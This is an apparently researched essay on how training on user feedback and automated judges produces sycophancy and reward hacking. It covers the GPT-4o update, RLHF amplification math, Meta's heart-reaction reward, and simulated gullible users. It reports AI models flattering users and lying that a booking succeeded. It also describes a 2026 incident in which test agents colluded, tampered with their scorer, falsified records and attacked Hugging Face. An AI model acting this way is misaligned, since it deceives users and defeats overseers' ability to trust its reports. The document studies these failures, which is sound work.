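AI judges are not a simple replacement either. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in view. When that reasoning was removed, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu also tried open pressure, correctly stating the model's choice but adding that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The thirteen models with valid results gave way at a median rate of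 91.4%. A policy that could address such a judge after its verdict could easily change the verdict, so designers should record it before the policy can reply.

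## What deployed systems have shown

Users of a deployed system rate answers to their own questions, and some of them act on the advice. Millions of users also reveal problems that a study of 200 people would miss. But when a developer updates a product for everyone at once, no group keeps the old version for comparison. The developer also seldom finds out whether the advice was good. An A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions, provides the comparison, but it still doesn't measure the true outcome if it records only how much people liked or used each version.

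### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users or agree with them when they needed correction. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

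OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

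A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest correction 1.0 and an agreeable answer 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the correction wins by 0.79 to 0.69. At 50%, the agreeable answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, although neither signal has changed. (OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because several things changed at once and neither account reports a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

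OpenAI's tests before launch missed the model's sycophancy. The company had no deployment test for it, and the results of its other offline tests looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to launch the model based on the users' approval, despite the testers' doubts.

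The A/B test wrongly favored the update, even though it had a control group. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that has learned to please raters will do well on such a test, much as a policy that has learned to fool one judge may fool a similar one.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model's behavior was a problem. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

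OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These changes mainly affect how it checks a finished model. For training, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

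That plan partly resembles hindsight feedback, since a user who rates the product weeks later may know whether its advice worked. But rating a system on satisfaction over a longer period can also reward it for changing what its users want. In Carroll and colleagues' example, showing Bob conspiracy theories increased the system's total reward only over more than two steps.

### How a small tilt grows

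Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. They start from the usual form of RLHF, which maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training finds the best possible policy, the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

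Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the learned reward, and β is the strength of optimisation.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the model can either agree or correct it, and people prefer the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons. A standard reward model fits this by scoring the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the ratio of agreeable answers to corrections by exp(0.2β).

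| Strength of optimisation, β | Agreement, starting from 50% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 73% | 3% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |

The comparison data are the same in every row. A model that starts out almost certain to correct the user changes less, at least until the optimisation is strong.

Agreement with a false belief rises exactly when the average of exp(βr) is higher for agreeable answers than for corrections. Under weak optimisation (small β), this happens when agreeable answers have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation (large β), a few very highly rated answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.2, while a tenth of agreeable answers have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, for an average of 0.1. Starting from 50%, agreement falls to 49% at β = 1 but rises to 85% at β = 5, so a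 developer who tried only light training would see the model become slightly more honest.

To see how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added mistaken beliefs to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the analysis predicts. Since correction earned the higher average reward on most prompts, the overall effect depends on which questions people ask and how large the difference in reward is for each.

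The paper also conjectures that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception tends to prefer an answer that repeats it. Thumbs-up ratings always come from the person who asked. Nobody has yet tested this, but if it is right, user ratings are a worse training signal than ratings from independent evaluators.

### The proposed correction

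Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(average of exp(βr) for agreeable answers / average for corrections)

or zero if this is negative. In the example in the table, λ is 0.2 at every β, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement where it started. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. It does nothing about sycophancy that the starting model already had.

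The paper does not test this correction by training a model. It cites a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty, but leaves open whether its own smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of RLHF. The correction requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes, as the REALab agent did with its tampering detector. Someone also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, which is feasible for trivia questions but much harder for advice about a marriage or a business plan.

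### Where the tilt comes from

Later work attributes less of the problem to human raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right and agreeing was therefore appropriate.

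The collections differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Votes from Chatbot Arena tilted 23.4 points in favour of agreement, while ratings in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries to study their values, tilted 2.3 points against it. The small averages therefore don't rule out amplification, because they can hide a strong tilt towards agreeing with false claims among many cases where agreement is harmless. The results do suggest that designers can reduce the problem by choosing who rates, what they rate and what question they answer.

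Replacing people with an AI judge can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong about the facts. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with these guides agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained with guides that favoured the opposite values. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

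Some sycophancy appears without further training. Placing a matching description of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Changing how a model is rewarded may not remove this effect, which depends on the information about the user in its context.

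### Products trained on users' reactions

Two reports from Meta describe deliberate training on users' reactions and include A/B tests. In the first, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to keep using the product.

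Researchers trained three versions of a chatbot, giving the reward for users' heart reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. With real users, the versions weighted 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version weighted 0. Both scored lower on the reward models for helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Their tone also became more bubbly. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and too much weight on hearts produced a model that kept writing farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

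The heart model had seemed very reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. It predicted hearts well, but users can give a heart to a farewell that didn't help them.

The second report, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests; the exception was version 12. The reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12's answers better than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual range of 50% to 65%, but engagement among people who used version 12 fell by 2.9%.

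A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. The policy had apparently learned the quirks of the first reward model but not the second. Nie and colleagues now treat a large disagreement between the two models as a warning and try to keep win rates below 65%. The next three versions did better, but the team changed other things too, so their improvement doesn't establish that 65% is the right limit.

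The team also decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, and often gave none when the model asked a useful clarifying question. A model trained on those reactions would learn to flatter and to stop asking clarifying questions. The team uses the predictions only to help choose examples for another stage of training.

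Version 12 failed on engagement, the measure Meta cared about. If a character had kept a lonely person chatting for longer than was good for them, the same A/B test would have counted that as a success.

### Simulated users who are easy to influence

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated users because exposing real people to a manipulative chatbot would be unethical. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, because they gave it better ratings when it did.

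Most real people wouldn't reward that, so the team made only some of the users susceptible, giving them background descriptions that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

This problem is hard to notice from average ratings. If 2% of users were susceptible and encouragement raised their approval from 40% to 90%, approval across all users would rise by one percentage point. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored no differently from the original.

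Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the result, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

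The simulated ratings came from language models, and the team chose situations where it expected trouble. The experiment shows what training will do if some users rate this way, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. Wen and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence from human evaluators, though on lower-stakes questions. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Hiding the evaluator's identity from the model is therefore a simple protection, but training on users' own ratings removes it.

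### Agents that interfered with their own evaluation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks tried to interfere with how they were scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the incident by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

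Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, so they looked for ways to alter the records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It relied heavily on AI agents, which it says were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. A small part of the activity was also missing from its data.

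METR's investigation covers events up to July 13. It excludes a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI has described in a presentation. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's separate report on the incident.

The GPT-4o episode and this one involved different routes to a high score. ChatGPT's users gave real ratings through a channel that worked correctly, so better security would not have helped. The agents in July targeted the scorer and the records it might read, and a better judge would help little if those records were false. Falsifying a record falls between the two routes, since it alters the channel to give the judge a false belief. In REALab, the experimenters deliberately put the reward within the agent's reach. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from the scoring, but they still directed much of their effort at it.

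The incident is weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour. It happened in an evaluation, so it doesn't show which rewards in earlier training had encouraged tampering, or whether decoupled feedback would have prevented it. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The proofs about decoupling deal with how an action affects its own score, and they may not cover agents that take risks for one another.

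### Whether developers use decoupling in production

No research paper appears to report a deployed product trained with decoupled approval, MONA, debate or hindsight feedback. The lack of papers is weak evidence about actual practice, because a laboratory could have kept such a method private or mentioned it only in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Heath still lists testing MONA with learned approval in areas with real risks as future work. One candidate area is content recommendation, where the main difficulty would be building an approval signal that measures value to the user rather than engagement.

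Meta's reports describe some related precautions. Han and colleagues combined three reward models, but each scored answers only to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model could not penalize an empty farewell given in answer to a "heart" prompt. Nie and colleagues came closer to a panel by comparing two reward models on new versions. They also kept retraining their judge on recent comparisons. The reward model from September 2024 correctly predicted only 57% of the next month's comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Adding that month's data raised this to 72%.
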